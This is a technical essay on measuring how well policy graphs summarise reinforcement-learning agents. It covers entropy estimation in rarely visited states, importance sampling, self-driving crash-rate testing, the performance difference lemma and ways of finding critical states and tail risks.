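The example can't show how often an analyst would be misled. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues say the problem becomes more likely as environments get larger and more complex. They don't test this, but it is plausible, since a larger environment can have many more harmless states to outweigh a critical one. The example also compares only graphs that leave out a colour. A graph with one more node would separate all three colours and have a lower action entropy than A, B or C under both averages. An analyst who knew anything about traffic lights would probably start with that graph. The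 danger is greater when nobody knows in advance which distinctions matter, or when a limit on the graph's size means some must be left out.

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built state machines from logs of language-model agents, where each state stands for the agent's last activity. Across twelve public datasets, the machines had between 7 and 43 states. One of their measures averages the surprise at the agent's next activity over all time steps, so it weights each state by how often the agent visits it. Nine of the datasets also record whether the agent succeeded at its task. With data like this, a researcher could build several graphs of the same agent and check how often choosing by each average gives the graph that best preserves the behaviour on which success depends.

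The closest available figures come from simulations used to choose between policies. *Metric Aggregation Divergence* (Zhang, Nie and Zhao, 2026) measured how often the ranking of policies reversed when two stages of the analysis summarised the same outcome differently. When one of the summaries was an entropy, the average reversal rate was 91% in a model of residential segregation, 68% in a model of wealth exchange and 10% in a model of predators and prey. These summaries are taken over time, not over an agent's states, so the percentages don't apply to policy graphs. But they vary so much between models that even a rate measured for one kind of agent might be of little use in predicting the rate for another.

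## Estimating the metric in states the agent seldom visits

The traffic-light example gave every probability exactly. An analyst studying a real agent has only a log of N time steps and must estimate P(s) and H(s) from the N_s logged visits to each state s.

Suppose the greenhouse log had stopped after the first day. The Cold state would have one visit, in which the controller closed the vent, so its estimated action entropy would be zero. The graph would show the controller always closing the vent when it is cold, contrary to the second night's data. Without the second day, the visitation-weighted average would fall from 0.875 to 0.75 bits, and the uniform average from 0.833 to 0.5.

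### Why counting makes an agent look too predictable

Errors of this kind tend to make the entropy estimate too low. If an agent picks between two actions with equal probability, its true entropy is 1 bit. After one visit, the log contains only one action, so the estimate is always 0. After two visits, the agent is equally likely to have repeated an action (estimate 0) or used both (estimate 1), so the expected estimate is 0.5 bits. After three visits, all the actions match with probability 1/4. Otherwise they split two to one, which gives an estimate of 0.918 bits, so the expected estimate is 0.75 · 0.918 = 0.69 bits.

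| Visits | Expected estimate (bits) | With the Miller–Madow correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The estimated probabilities are correct on average, but the entropy computed from them is not. Entropy is concave, so the average entropy of several distributions is at most the entropy of their average. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) uses this to prove that the expected estimate never exceeds the true entropy, although an individual estimate can. For example, if an agent takes one of its two actions 5% of the time in a state, the true entropy is 0.29 bits, but two visits in which it takes each action once give an estimate of 1 bit.

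When a state has many visits and K possible actions, the expected shortfall is about (K − 1)/(2 · N_s) nats. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. The Miller–Madow correction, which *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) credits to a 1955 paper by Miller, adds the shortfall back. It replaces K with m, the number of different actions logged for that state.

```
H_MM(s) = Ĥ(s) + (m − 1) / (2 · N_s · ln 2)
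```

Here Ĥ(s) is the estimate from counts. The correction works well at ten visits, but at one visit m is 1, so the added term is zero. *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023), which covers sequences whose entries depend on earlier ones, stops at this first-order correction because later terms involve the unknown true probabilities. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) shows that counting is reliable in general only if observations far outnumber possible outcomes, and cites earlier work showing that Miller–Madow doesn't remove this requirement. The outcomes for state entropy are pairs of an action and a next state, so it needs more data than action entropy.

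The correction is still useful for checking a comparison. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) estimates entropy from only five sampled answers at each step of a language model's reasoning, so the correction can be as large as 0.4 nats, or 0.58 bits. The paper finds that correcting the estimates would not change which chains of reasoning it classifies as having steadily falling entropy. An analyst can check the ranking of two policy graphs in the same way, but the estimated entropy of any node visited only once will still be zero after the correction.

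### The effect on each average

If every node has a reasonable number of visits, we can add up the first-order shortfalls. In the visitation-weighted average, the weight N_s/N cancels the N_s in the denominator of each shortfall.

```
Shortfall, weighted ≈ Σ(s) (K_s − 1) / (2 · N · ln 2)

Shortfall, uniform  ≈ (1/n) · Σ(s) (K_s − 1) / (2 · N_s · ln 2)
```

The weighted shortfall depends on the length of the log and the number of nodes, but not on how the visits divide among them. For 20 nodes with three actions each, it is about 0.06 bits with a 500-step log and negligible with 600,000 steps. The uniform shortfall depends mostly on the nodes with the fewest visits, so a longer log helps only if it adds visits to those nodes.

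A baseline agent in Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup, may show the same effect. It picks among six actions at random, so its true action entropy is log₂ 6, or 2.585 bits, under any discretiser. In one kitchen, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measured a weighted average of 2.57 bits with their simplest discretiser and 2.54 with their most detailed one. The agent can't have become more predictable, so the decrease probably comes from having fewer visits per node.

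The uniform average over states can be much further off than the average weighted by visits. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability in every state, so that both true averages are 1 bit. Its log has 900 visits to one common state and one visit to each of 100 rare states. The estimated entropy is almost exactly 1 bit in the common state and zero in each rare state, where the log contains only one action. The estimated uniform average is therefore about 0.01 bits, while the visit-weighted average is about 0.9 bits.

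```
Weighted = 0.9 · 1 + 100 · 0.001 · 0  = 0.90 bits

Uniform  = (1 + 100 · 0) / 101        = 0.01 bits
```

The uniform average makes a completely unpredictable agent look almost perfectly predictable, because it gives each false zero the same weight as the one good estimate. The weighted average is much closer to the true value, but the estimates for the rare states are still poor. Changing the entropy of one of these states from 0 to 1 bit would change the weighted average by only 0.001, even if that state is critical.

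An analyst who wants equal weights therefore needs enough visits to every node. Dropping nodes with too few visits would remove the false zeros, but it would also remove the rare states that equal weights were chosen to capture. Merging those nodes into larger ones keeps their visits but may combine situations in which the agent behaves differently. Publishing the number of visits beside each node's entropy seems better, because readers can then see whether a zero comes from many visits or only one.

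### States that never appear in the log

A state that never occurs in the log has no node, so both averages omit it. If each time step were an independent draw, a log of N steps would miss state s with probability (1 − P(s))^N.

| P(s) | Expected visits in 500 steps | Chance of missing it | Expected visits in 600,000 steps | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 0.7% | 6,000 | Almost 0 |
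| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 61% | 600 | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 60 | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 99.95% | 0.6 | 55% |

CAPS builds its graphs from at most 500 steps, so it would usually miss a state that occurs once in 10,000. It would take about 30,000 steps to have a 95% chance of seeing such a state at least once. Liu and colleagues collect around 100,000 samples to train a separate network that predicts how likely the agent is to fail. Those samples would include the state about ten times. The Overcooked graphs come from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps, or up to 600,000 steps in total.

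These figures are optimistic because consecutive steps are not independent. If a rare state lasts 20 steps whenever it arises, 60 visits come from only about three separate occasions, and the chance of missing the state in the larger log rises from almost nothing to 5%. The agent may also behave similarly throughout each occasion, so 60 such visits provide less information about its behaviour than 60 separate ones would.

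Even the larger log missed some states. In one later run, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues watched an Overcooked agent carry soup to the serving point while an onion lay on the counter in front of it, a state that was not in the graph. The agent then got stuck, alternating between trying to interact with the onion's tile and turning away. The researchers suggest that the agent had never encountered this situation in training either.

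They also propose using similar states to make up for missing observations, though this is less reliable. They measure similarity by counting the features on which two states differ. This could have been misleading here, because the most similar states in the graph would probably have been ones where the agent carried soup to the serving point with no onion in the way and delivered it.

An analyst can estimate the share of future steps that will fall in states missing from the graph. A standard estimate, due to Good and Turing, divides the number of states seen exactly once by the number of steps. For the log with 100 rare states, this gives 100/1,000, so about 10% of future steps should fall in unseen states. *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013) describes entropy estimators that make a similar allowance for unseen outcomes. An analyst cannot use any of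 these methods to determine whether the unseen states are critical.

### Starting runs in rare states

If the analyst has a simulator, the simplest remedy is to place the agent in the rare state many times and record what it does. CAPS includes a version of this. Liu and colleagues start runs in critical states, force the agent to take an action other than its usual one, then let it continue and measure how long it takes to finish and how often it fails. To estimate action entropy, the analyst would leave out the forced action and record the agent's own choice.

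A hundred starts in the Cold state would give a good estimate of H_a(Cold) but no information about P(Cold), because the analyst chose the number of starts. The weighted average must therefore take P(s) from an ordinary log. Adding the hundred starts to the sixteen-step greenhouse log would raise the Cold state's apparent share from 12.5% to 88%. The starts must also include a realistic mix of situations within the Cold state. If they were all on dry nights, the controller would close the vent every time, and the estimate of H_a(Cold) would again be falsely zero.

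This remedy works only for states the analyst knows about. CAPS searches the nodes of its graph for critical states, so it can't start a run in a state its 500 steps never reached.

Subset simulation can reach such states in stages. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes it as splitting the probability of a rare event into a product of the probabilities of more frequent events. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 might have four stages, with one run in ten passing each. The analyst starts each new stage from the runs that passed the previous one, then multiplies the four pass rates to estimate the event's probability. With 1,000 runs per stage, the standard error would be about 19% of that probability if the restarted runs behaved like independent ones. In 4,000 ordinary runs, the event has a 67% chance of never happening.

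### Sampling rare situations more often

Importance sampling changes the environment so that rare situations are common, then gives each result a weight that undoes the change. If P(x) is the natural probability of situation x and q(x) its probability in the altered environment, the natural average of any outcome f is

```
E[f] ≈ (1/n) · Σ(i) w_i · f(x_i)        w_i = P(x_i) / q(x_i)
```

where the n situations come from q. Suppose a hard frost occurs on one night in 1,000, and the controller then opens the vent half the time and loses the seedlings. The true loss rate is 0.0005 per night, and a simulation of 1,000 natural nights has a 61% chance of containing no loss at all. Now suppose the analyst makes frost occur on half of the simulated nights. A frosty night has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and about 250 of the 1,000 nights end in a loss.

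```
Estimated loss rate = 250 · 0.002 / 1000 = 0.0005
```

The standard error is about 5% of the estimate. Simulating natural nights would take about 670,000 of them to be as precise.

For a policy graph, the weights belong on the counts, because entropy isn't a simple average of outcomes.

```
P̂(a|s) = (total weight of visits to s with action a) / (total weight of visits to s)
```

Weighting the samples matters whenever the altered environment changes the mix of situations inside a node, such as the share of cold nights that are damp. The analyst can then compute H_a(s) as usual and take either average. The uniform average improves most, because its worst errors come from nodes with few visits. The weighted average also requires P(s), which is the node's total weight divided by the number of samples.

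Importance sampling requires known probabilities. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) discusses choosing unusually demanding routes for road tests, which produces more events per mile but doesn't by itself show how often those events would happen in ordinary driving. The paper suggests using importance sampling to quantify the effect. Similarly, someone who adds "interesting" episodes to an agent's log without recording how they were chosen can't calculate the weights needed to correct for that selection.

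### Results from driving tests

Researchers who test self-driving cars have studied this problem the most, because dangerous events on the road are rare. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, define the rarity r of an event as −log₁₀ of its probability, so an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has r = 4. They consider a neural network whose training signal comes only from rare events. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that estimating this signal from all the data gives at least 10^r times the variance of an estimate that sets every ordinary sample's contribution to zero. The factor 10^r equals 1 divided by the event's probability, so the growth they describe as exponential is exponential only in r, which is a logarithm.

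They also warn that importance sampling can fail in complex traffic. An episode's weight is the product of one ratio per manoeuvre, and a long product can become extremely large or small. If each of 20 ratios is either 2 or 1/2, the weights range from about a millionth to about a million, so a few episodes can determine the estimate.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits this problem by altering only one vehicle at a time. At each moment, the simulator scores every possible manoeuvre of each surrounding vehicle by multiplying how often human drivers make it by how likely it is to cause a crash. The vehicle with the highest total score becomes more likely to make its dangerous manoeuvres, while the others behave naturally and contribute a ratio of 1. Because the crash estimates come from a model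 of human drivers and may be wrong for the car under test, the researchers mix some natural behaviour into the altered vehicle's choices.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 × 10⁻⁶. Their simulated human traffic crashed at a rate of 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ per mile, close to the real human rate. An earlier version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), reports about 3,500 test episodes over 936 hours.

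Autoware crashes about once every 330 miles, a rate that ordinary simulation could have measured without much trouble. The method is more valuable for a system about as safe as a human driver, which would crash only about three times in a million simulated miles. A related method, which trains the surrounding traffic by reinforcement learning, made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster in track tests.

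Estimates of this kind also depend on the simulated traffic and the human benchmark. *TeraSim* (2025) tested Autoware's planning module with perfect information about its surroundings and found 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, about 2,000 times its human benchmark of 1.86 × 10⁻⁶. More than half of the difference between "2,000 times" and "1,000 times" comes from the benchmark. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises studies that report failure rates without statistical evidence that the rates reflect real-world outcomes.

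Besides measuring the crash rate, Liu, Wang and colleagues test individual skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in, on cases from low to high risk, with more drawn from the high-risk range. In these tests they ignore how often each case occurs, because they want to know whether the car has the skill at all. Autoware passed the tests for 6 of 14 skills, and hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of test runs. The researchers report both the crash rate and the skill results, which measure different things, much as the weighted and uniform averages do. They also cite a study in which over 90% of self-driving car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so testing only rare situations would miss many failures.

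### Acting to fill gaps in the graph

In their 2025 paper, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest, as future work, a policy designed to explore parts of the graph with few or no observations. This would improve the world model, P(s′|s,a), by showing what happens after actions that the agent rarely takes. But forced actions are not evidence about what the agent would choose. If the analyst counted them as the agent's own, a controller that always closes the vent in the cold would appear uncertain. A safer procedure is to let the exploring policy steer to a rare state, then return control to the original agent and record only what it does from there.

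### When the conditions of use change

In one Overcooked kitchen, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found that an agent spent 80% of its time waiting for its partner to pass onions. With a more helpful partner, the same policy would produce very different visitation probabilities.

If the mix of situations inside each node stays the same, the analyst can keep the old entropies and replace only the weights. Suppose the greenhouse controller moves to a colder site, where the shares of Mild, Hot and Cold are 0.5, 0.125 and 0.375.

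```
Weighted, old site = 0.5 · 1.5 + 0.375 · 0 + 0.125 · 1 = 0.875 bits

Weighted, new site = 0.5 · 1.5 + 0.125 · 0 + 0.375 · 1 = 1.125 bits
```

The uniform average is still 0.833. But the entropy of Cold is estimated from only two visits, and any error in it now counts three times as much in the weighted average. Weighting by visits limits the effect of poor estimates only while the rarely visited states remain rare.

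New conditions can also change what happens within a node or create states that the old log lacks, and new weights can't correct for either. Liu, Wang and colleagues measured Autoware's crash rate on simulated urban roads with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and without rain or snow, so the figure doesn't apply to a winter night. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that a change in sensors, policies, traffic rules or operating conditions may invalidate earlier experience. They recommend rechecking old records after such a change and giving less weight to any that no longer apply, or discarding them.

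## Weighting states by what is at stake

More data would improve the entropy estimates for rare states, but entropy does not measure how much reward a wrong action loses. An analyst who knows the agent's reward function can add that loss. Reinforcement learning theory gives the exact weights for it, which are visitation probabilities different from those in the agent's log.

### The cost of a surrogate's errors

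The action value Q(s,a) is the total reward the original agent would collect from state s onwards if it took action a once and then followed its own policy. The state value V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) over the actions the agent chooses in s. The advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s) is how much better a is than the agent's usual behaviour. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which keeps the totals finite.

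Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the difference in reward between any two policies, now known as the performance difference lemma. For a surrogate and the agent it imitates, it reads

```
η(surrogate) − η(original) = 1/(1−γ) · Σ(s) d(s) · Σ(a) P_sur(a|s) · A(s,a)
```

Here η is a policy's average reward per step, with later steps discounted by γ. The share of time the surrogate spends in s, discounted in the same way, is d(s), and P_sur(a|s) is the probability that the surrogate takes action a there. Kakade and Langford multiply all values by 1 − γ to put them on the scale of one step's reward, and the factor 1/(1−γ) undoes this for the advantages. With unscaled values the factor disappears, and changing the sign gives the surrogate's loss:

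```
Loss per step = Σ(s) P_sur(s) · c(s)

c(s)          = Σ(a) P_sur(a|s) · [V(s) − Q(s,a)]
```

The overall loss is the sum over states of c(s), the expected loss from the surrogate's choice in state s, weighted by how often the surrogate visits s. *Adaptive Approximate Policy Iteration* (2020) proves a version without discounting, in which P_sur(s) is the share of time steps the surrogate spends in s.

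The formula is exact because we can replace the original agent with the surrogate one step at a time. Suppose the surrogate acts for k steps and the original agent acts from then on. Letting the surrogate act for one more step changes only that action, which lowers the expected total by c(s), where s is the state the surrogate has reached. Adding up these changes for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the full difference between the original agent acting throughout and the surrogate acting throughout.

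The states in the lemma are the real situations, not the nodes of a policy graph. A surrogate uses the same action probabilities everywhere in a node, but the consequences of an action can differ between situations in the node. The lemma can therefore detect a bad merger that node entropies don't show, but for the same reason an analyst can't calculate c(s) from the graph alone.

At the traffic light, actions don't affect the next colour, so a poor choice loses only immediate reward. As before, going up earns 1 on green and −1 on red.

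```
Graph A (red and yellow merged)      0
Graph B (yellow and green merged)    0.05 · 10/11             = 0.045
Graph C (red and green merged)       0.05 · 0.9 + 0.45 · 0.1  = 0.09
```

These match the losses in the surrogates' rewards, and they put the graphs in the right order. The weights are still visitation probabilities, which gave the reverse order when the metric was action entropy. Weighting the three colours' losses equally gives 0, 0.30 and 0.33, which also puts the graphs in the right order, but these numbers no longer represent reward per step.

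A large enough loss can make up for a state's rarity in a visitation-weighted average, but action entropy can't because it has an upper limit. If a state has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the surrogate loses 10,000 points there, the state adds 1 point to the average loss per step, as much as losing 1 point at every step. With four possible actions, action entropy is at most 2 bits, so the same state could add at most 0.0002 bits to the average entropy, however dangerous it was.

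The two losses are equal on average, but the rare one is much harder to measure. In 10,000 independent steps, the state has a 37% chance of never occurring, which would give an estimated loss of zero. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value would take about a million steps.

### Whose visits to count

The lemma uses the surrogate's state visits, but the log contains the original agent's visits. The difference matters when the surrogate's mistakes lead it to states the original agent never reaches.

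Suppose a simulated car earns one point for each step on the road and none on the verge. The original agent never leaves the road, though it would steer back at once if someone put it on the verge. The surrogate leaves the road on 1% of its road steps. Its training log contains nothing about the verge, and once there it steers back on only 1% of steps. It spends half its time on the verge, so it loses an average of half a point per step. Each error loses one point because it adds one step off the road.

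```
Weighted by the surrogate's visits   0.5 · 0.01 + 0.5 · 0.99 = 0.5
Weighted by the original's visits    1 · 0.01 + 0 · 0.99     = 0.01
```

The weights from the log understate the loss by a factor of fifty. Swapping the two policies in the lemma gives an exact formula that uses the original's visits but the surrogate's action values. Both versions require running or simulating the surrogate. Using the original's visits with the original's action values is an approximation that is good only if the surrogate stays close to the original's usual states.

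Kakade and Langford saw a related problem in training and argued for more uniform weights. They point out that an agent's average reward hardly responds to better choices in states it rarely visits, even when those choices are necessary for near-optimal performance. In one of their examples, an agent with two states spends 20% of its time in one of them at first. As it learns to do better in the other state, that share drops as low as one in ten million, and progress stalls. They propose starting the agent in a wider range of states, so that training covers states it wouldn't otherwise reach.

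The same reasoning gives the uniform average a useful property. If the original agent is optimal, no c(s) is negative, and no P_sur(s) can be greater than 1, so

```
Σ(s) P_sur(s) · c(s)  ≤  Σ(s) c(s)  =  n · (uniform average of c)
```

The loss per step is at most n times the uniform average of the cost, no matter how often the surrogate visits each state. For the car, the uniform average is 0.5, so the limit is 1 point per step, and the true loss is 0.5. The 0.01 from the log gives no such limit. But with thousands of states, the limit may be too loose to be useful, and computing it requires the cost in every state, including those nobody has observed.

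Kakade and Langford also suggest mixing the two sets of weights. If half the weight is spread equally over the n states and half follows how often each state is visited, the loss is at most 2n times the mixed average. The mixed average still reflects what happens in common states.

### Errors that cancel

A surrogate can lose no reward and still misrepresent the agent, as the greenhouse surrogate that ignores humidity does. If an open vent kills ten seedlings on any cold night, that surrogate loses five fewer seedlings than the agent on an average damp night and five more on an average dry one, so the differences cancel.

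Ignoring the sign of each state's cost prevents this. Cold nights make up an eighth of the controller's time steps, so

```
Σ(s) P(s) · |c(s)| = 0.125 · 5 = 0.625 seedlings per step
```

Absolute cost also counts a surrogate's improvements as errors, which is appropriate when the aim is to explain the agent.

An alternative is to measure how much the surrogate's choices differ from the agent's and multiply by the stakes. Let g(s) be the gap between the highest and lowest action values in a state. Let D(s) be the disagreement, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities. The absolute cost can never exceed the product:

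```
|c(s)| ≤ g(s) · D(s)
```

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) uses the performance difference lemma to derive a cruder bound of this kind, replacing each state's own gap with the largest value that any action could have in any state. Disagreement that isn't weighted by stakes can therefore still bound the loss, but only by treating every state as if its stakes were as high as possible.

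The product can rank graphs in the wrong order even when the gap for each state is correct. The next table applies three measures to the traffic light, weighting each colour by how often the original agent visits it. The surrogate's visit frequencies are the same in this example. The last row multiplies each colour's gap by the entropy of the node that contains it.

| Measure | Graph A | Graph B | Graph C |
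|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute cost | 0 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| Gap × disagreement | 0.158 | 0.045 | 0.09 |
| Gap × action entropy | 0.547 | 0.735 | 0.948 |

Multiplying the gap by disagreement ranks A as the worst graph, although its surrogate loses nothing. At a red light, A's surrogate goes left 68% of the time, while the agent goes left a third of the time. Red has a large gap because going up is bad there, so this difference counts heavily even though left, down and right are all equally good. Multiplying the gap by entropy puts A, B and C in the right order, but it gives the exact graph, which has one node per colour, a score of 0.713, worse than A's. The measure has to account for which actions the surrogate gets wrong as well as how important the state is.

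### Using action values to find critical states

Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning have mostly used stakes to select states, not to weight them in an average. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, selects the moments in an agent's behavior with the largest gap between the best and worst action values and shows them to a person, typically as short videos.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared HIGHLIGHTS with a summary of the states the agent visits most often, which is close to comparing weighting by stakes with weighting by visits. Participants had to work out what several agents prioritised, such as ordinary pills, power pills or ghosts in Pacman. HIGHLIGHTS helped them in Pacman, but showing how each kind of reward contributed to an action's value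 helped more. The study is only indirect evidence about critical states, because people can recognise an agent's priorities without being able to predict its serious mistakes.

For Pacman, Septon and colleagues used the gap between the best and second-best actions. This choice of measure matters when several actions are equally good, as they are at a red light.

| Signal | Yellow | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
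| Best action value minus worst (HIGHLIGHTS) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| State value minus worst action value (VIPER) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best action value minus second best | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent's action entropy, where low means critical | 0 bits | 1.585 bits | 0 bits |

The gap between the best and worst actions identifies states where at least one mistake would be serious, while the gap between the best and second-best actions identifies only those where every mistake would be, which excludes red.

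VIPER, also from 2018, uses stakes to build an explanation. It trains a sequence of decision trees to imitate an agent and samples training examples according to how critical they are, as Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) describe in an earlier survey of explainable reinforcement learning. It measures criticality as the state's value, V(s), minus the value of the worst action, so a state where every action is equally good has a weight of zero.

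Sampling the traffic-light log in this way would remove yellow and leave 90% red and 10% green. Graph B's yellow-or-green node would then contain only green examples, and its surrogate would go up on every green light and earn the full reward. But it would also go up on every yellow light, where the real agent always goes left, so the graph would be wrong about the agent on half of all time steps. Weighting by stakes protects performance but reduces accuracy in harmless states. This may suit someone who wants a simple replacement for the agent, but it is less suitable for predicting what the agent will do next.

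All three value-based signals need estimates of the action values. Some agents learn these in training. For others, an analyst with a simulator can start from a state, force each action in turn, let the agent continue and compare the average rewards.

Random error makes the estimated gaps between the best and worst actions too large, because the highest estimate is likely to be too high and the lowest too low. Suppose four actions are equally good, total reward has a standard deviation of 10 points and the analyst runs each action 100 times. The true gap is zero, but the expected estimate is about 2 points. With four runs per action, it would be about 10. Poorly sampled states therefore look more critical than they are, but their entropy estimates usually make the agent look too predictable.

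### Low entropy as a substitute

Action entropy is easier to obtain than a value gap because it requires only the agent's action probabilities. CAPS uses low entropy to mark 10% of its nodes as critical. For agents that don't output probabilities, Liu and colleagues use the gap between the highest and lowest action values.

At the traffic light, the entropy rule marks yellow and misses red. How often it fails this way probably depends on how the agent was trained. Many training methods add a small reward for acting unpredictably, which gives the agent a reason to act randomly wherever its choice doesn't matter. Such an agent would tend towards all four actions equally on yellow (2 bits), the three safe ones equally on red (1.585 bits) and always up on green (0 bits). Entropy would then put the colours in a sensible order. The agent in the example instead has a fixed habit on yellow that earns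 it nothing, and such habits mislead the rule.

Another drawback of the 10% cut-off is that it marks about two nodes in a 20-node graph as critical, whether the task contains ten dangerous situations or none. Liu and colleagues call the percentage arbitrary and say that it affects only how many critical nodes they present.

More recent work also separates uncertainty from importance. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, studied when a learning agent should pay for advice from a language model. They point out that an agent may be in an unfamiliar state where every plausible estimate favours the same action, so advice would change nothing. In a familiar state, a small change in the estimates may be enough to change the best action. (The uncertainty here is about the value of actions, not about which action the agent will take.)

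In tests on simple grid-world tasks, an agent that asked for advice whenever it was uncertain did worse than one that never asked. A controller that estimated how much the advice was worth improved the average return by about 0.03 on one task. It made 75 to 82 requests over 60 episodes, compared with about 3,400 for an agent that always asked. On a second task, the controller made no clear difference.

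These results are weak evidence that the controller found the critical states. Making the same number of requests early in each episode worked about as well, which suggests that the benefit came from requesting advice rarely. Also, the uncertainty rule failed partly because its threshold was so easy to meet that it triggered requests in almost every state.

### Worst cases and tails

The average loss can stay low despite a disaster if the disaster is rare enough. An analyst worried about this can instead summarise the losses by their maximum, their 95% quantile (the level that losses stay at or below 95% of the time), or their conditional value at risk (the average loss within the worst share of cases, such as the worst 5%).

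Suppose three surrogates each run the greenhouse for 1,000 nights, and we count the seedlings each one loses to errors the original controller would not have made.

| Extra losses in 1,000 nights | Mean per night | 95% quantile | Average of worst 5% | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 seedling on 200 nights | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 seedlings on 20 nights | 0.2 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 100 seedlings on 1 night | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 100 |

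The surrogate that loses 100 seedlings in one night has the best mean and the worst maximum. The 95% quantile gives it a perfect score, because its only bad night falls within the 5% that the quantile ignores. By conditional value at risk, the surrogate with many small losses is the best and the one with 20 bad nights is the worst. This ranking depends on the share of worst nights chosen, and over the worst 0.1%, the surrogate with one bad night would score 100 and come last.

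If no cost is negative, the average of the worst 5% can be at most 20 times the mean. The last two surrogates are exactly at that limit.

Quantiles and conditional value at risk still require a choice between visitation weights and equal weights, because "the worst 5%" can mean 5% of time steps or 5% of states. The maximum avoids this choice, since it is the same under any weights that leave no state out, and splitting a node into identical copies doesn't change it. But it depends heavily on the sample. If the 1,000 nights didn't include the 100-seedling loss, the surrogate would appear flawless.

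A worst-case summary also depends on the choice of metric, and the state with the highest entropy is not necessarily the most dangerous. In graph B, the red node has the highest action entropy, 1.585 bits, but the surrogate never makes a costly mistake there. All of the loss occurs on green, inside a node with only 0.439 bits. Someone who used the maximum to choose which part of the graph to repair first would pick red.

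*Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) uses an artificial example to show that average and worst-case measures can disagree completely. The paper is about data analysis, where researchers make many choices that can affect a result, such as how to treat missing values. Its method, DECIDE, runs the analysis with every combination of choices. To judge one decision, it groups the runs that differ only in that decision, measures how much the outcome varies within each group, and summarises the variation over all groups.

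The example has twelve yes-or-no decisions and therefore 4,096 runs. Five routine decisions each change the model's accuracy by 0.044 to 0.060. Six "trigger" decisions each add 0.02. The twelfth lowers accuracy by 0.30 if all six triggers are switched on and otherwise has no effect.

| Decision | Average variance | Rank | Largest range | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important routine decision | 0.000900 | 1 | 0.060 | 8 |
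| Each trigger | 0.000405 | 6–11 | 0.280 | 2–7 |
| Twelfth decision | 0.000352 | 12 | 0.300 | 1 |

Rewolinski and colleagues rank the twelfth decision last by average effect, because it makes no difference in 98.4% of its groups, but first by largest effect. They say neither ranking is wrong, because the average describes a typical run and the largest effect shows the worst a decision can do.

The groups here are much like an agent's states, and the average weights them all equally, so enough harmless cases can hide a rare danger. The reversal also depends on the size of the failure. If the twelfth decision lowered accuracy by 0.50 instead of 0.30, its average variance would be 0.00098, higher than that of any routine decision.

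### When expected loss understates a catastrophe

Averaging losses treats a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 10,000 points as equivalent to losing 1 point for certain. Many people would not accept this if the large loss were a death or the end of a company. The lemma accounts for one effect of an irreversible failure, because V(s) counts all the reward that the agent can no longer earn afterwards. It does not account for any effects that the reward leaves out.

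Training rewards can be a poor guide to harm. In the driving task that Septon and colleagues used, a crash carries a 3-point penalty and ends the episode, while one of the agents gets 15 points for driving in the right-hand lane. Most of what an agent loses by crashing is therefore the reward it would have earned in the rest of the 80-step episode, so it loses much less by crashing near the end than near the start. Action values based on these rewards would make late crashes look fairly unimportant.

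A larger penalty would help, but someone has to choose it, and one number may not be enough. Ma and colleagues argue that multiplying probability by severity hides differences that should affect a decision. Two situations on the road can have the same score even though a driver can recover from only one of them. They would keep physical harm, social effects and the progress of the journey separate. They also suggest treating a possible event as important if considering it changes the ranking of the available actions or rules one out, which doesn't require a single score. A pedestrian who might step out from behind a parked van passes this test even if the chance is small. They report no experiments on this proposal.

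For policy graphs, a simple precaution is to report the largest cost in any state alongside the average, with the number of visits it is based on.

### When the reward is missing or wrong

An outside auditor may have no access to the agent's reward, as Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out, and the agent may not pursue that reward rationally. The agent's value estimates are an unsafe substitute because they contain its mistakes. If the greenhouse controller has never learned that cold air kills seedlings, it will estimate almost the same value for opening and closing the vent. The gap in the Cold state will be close to zero, so a method like HIGHLIGHTS will leave out the state where the controller does the most damage.

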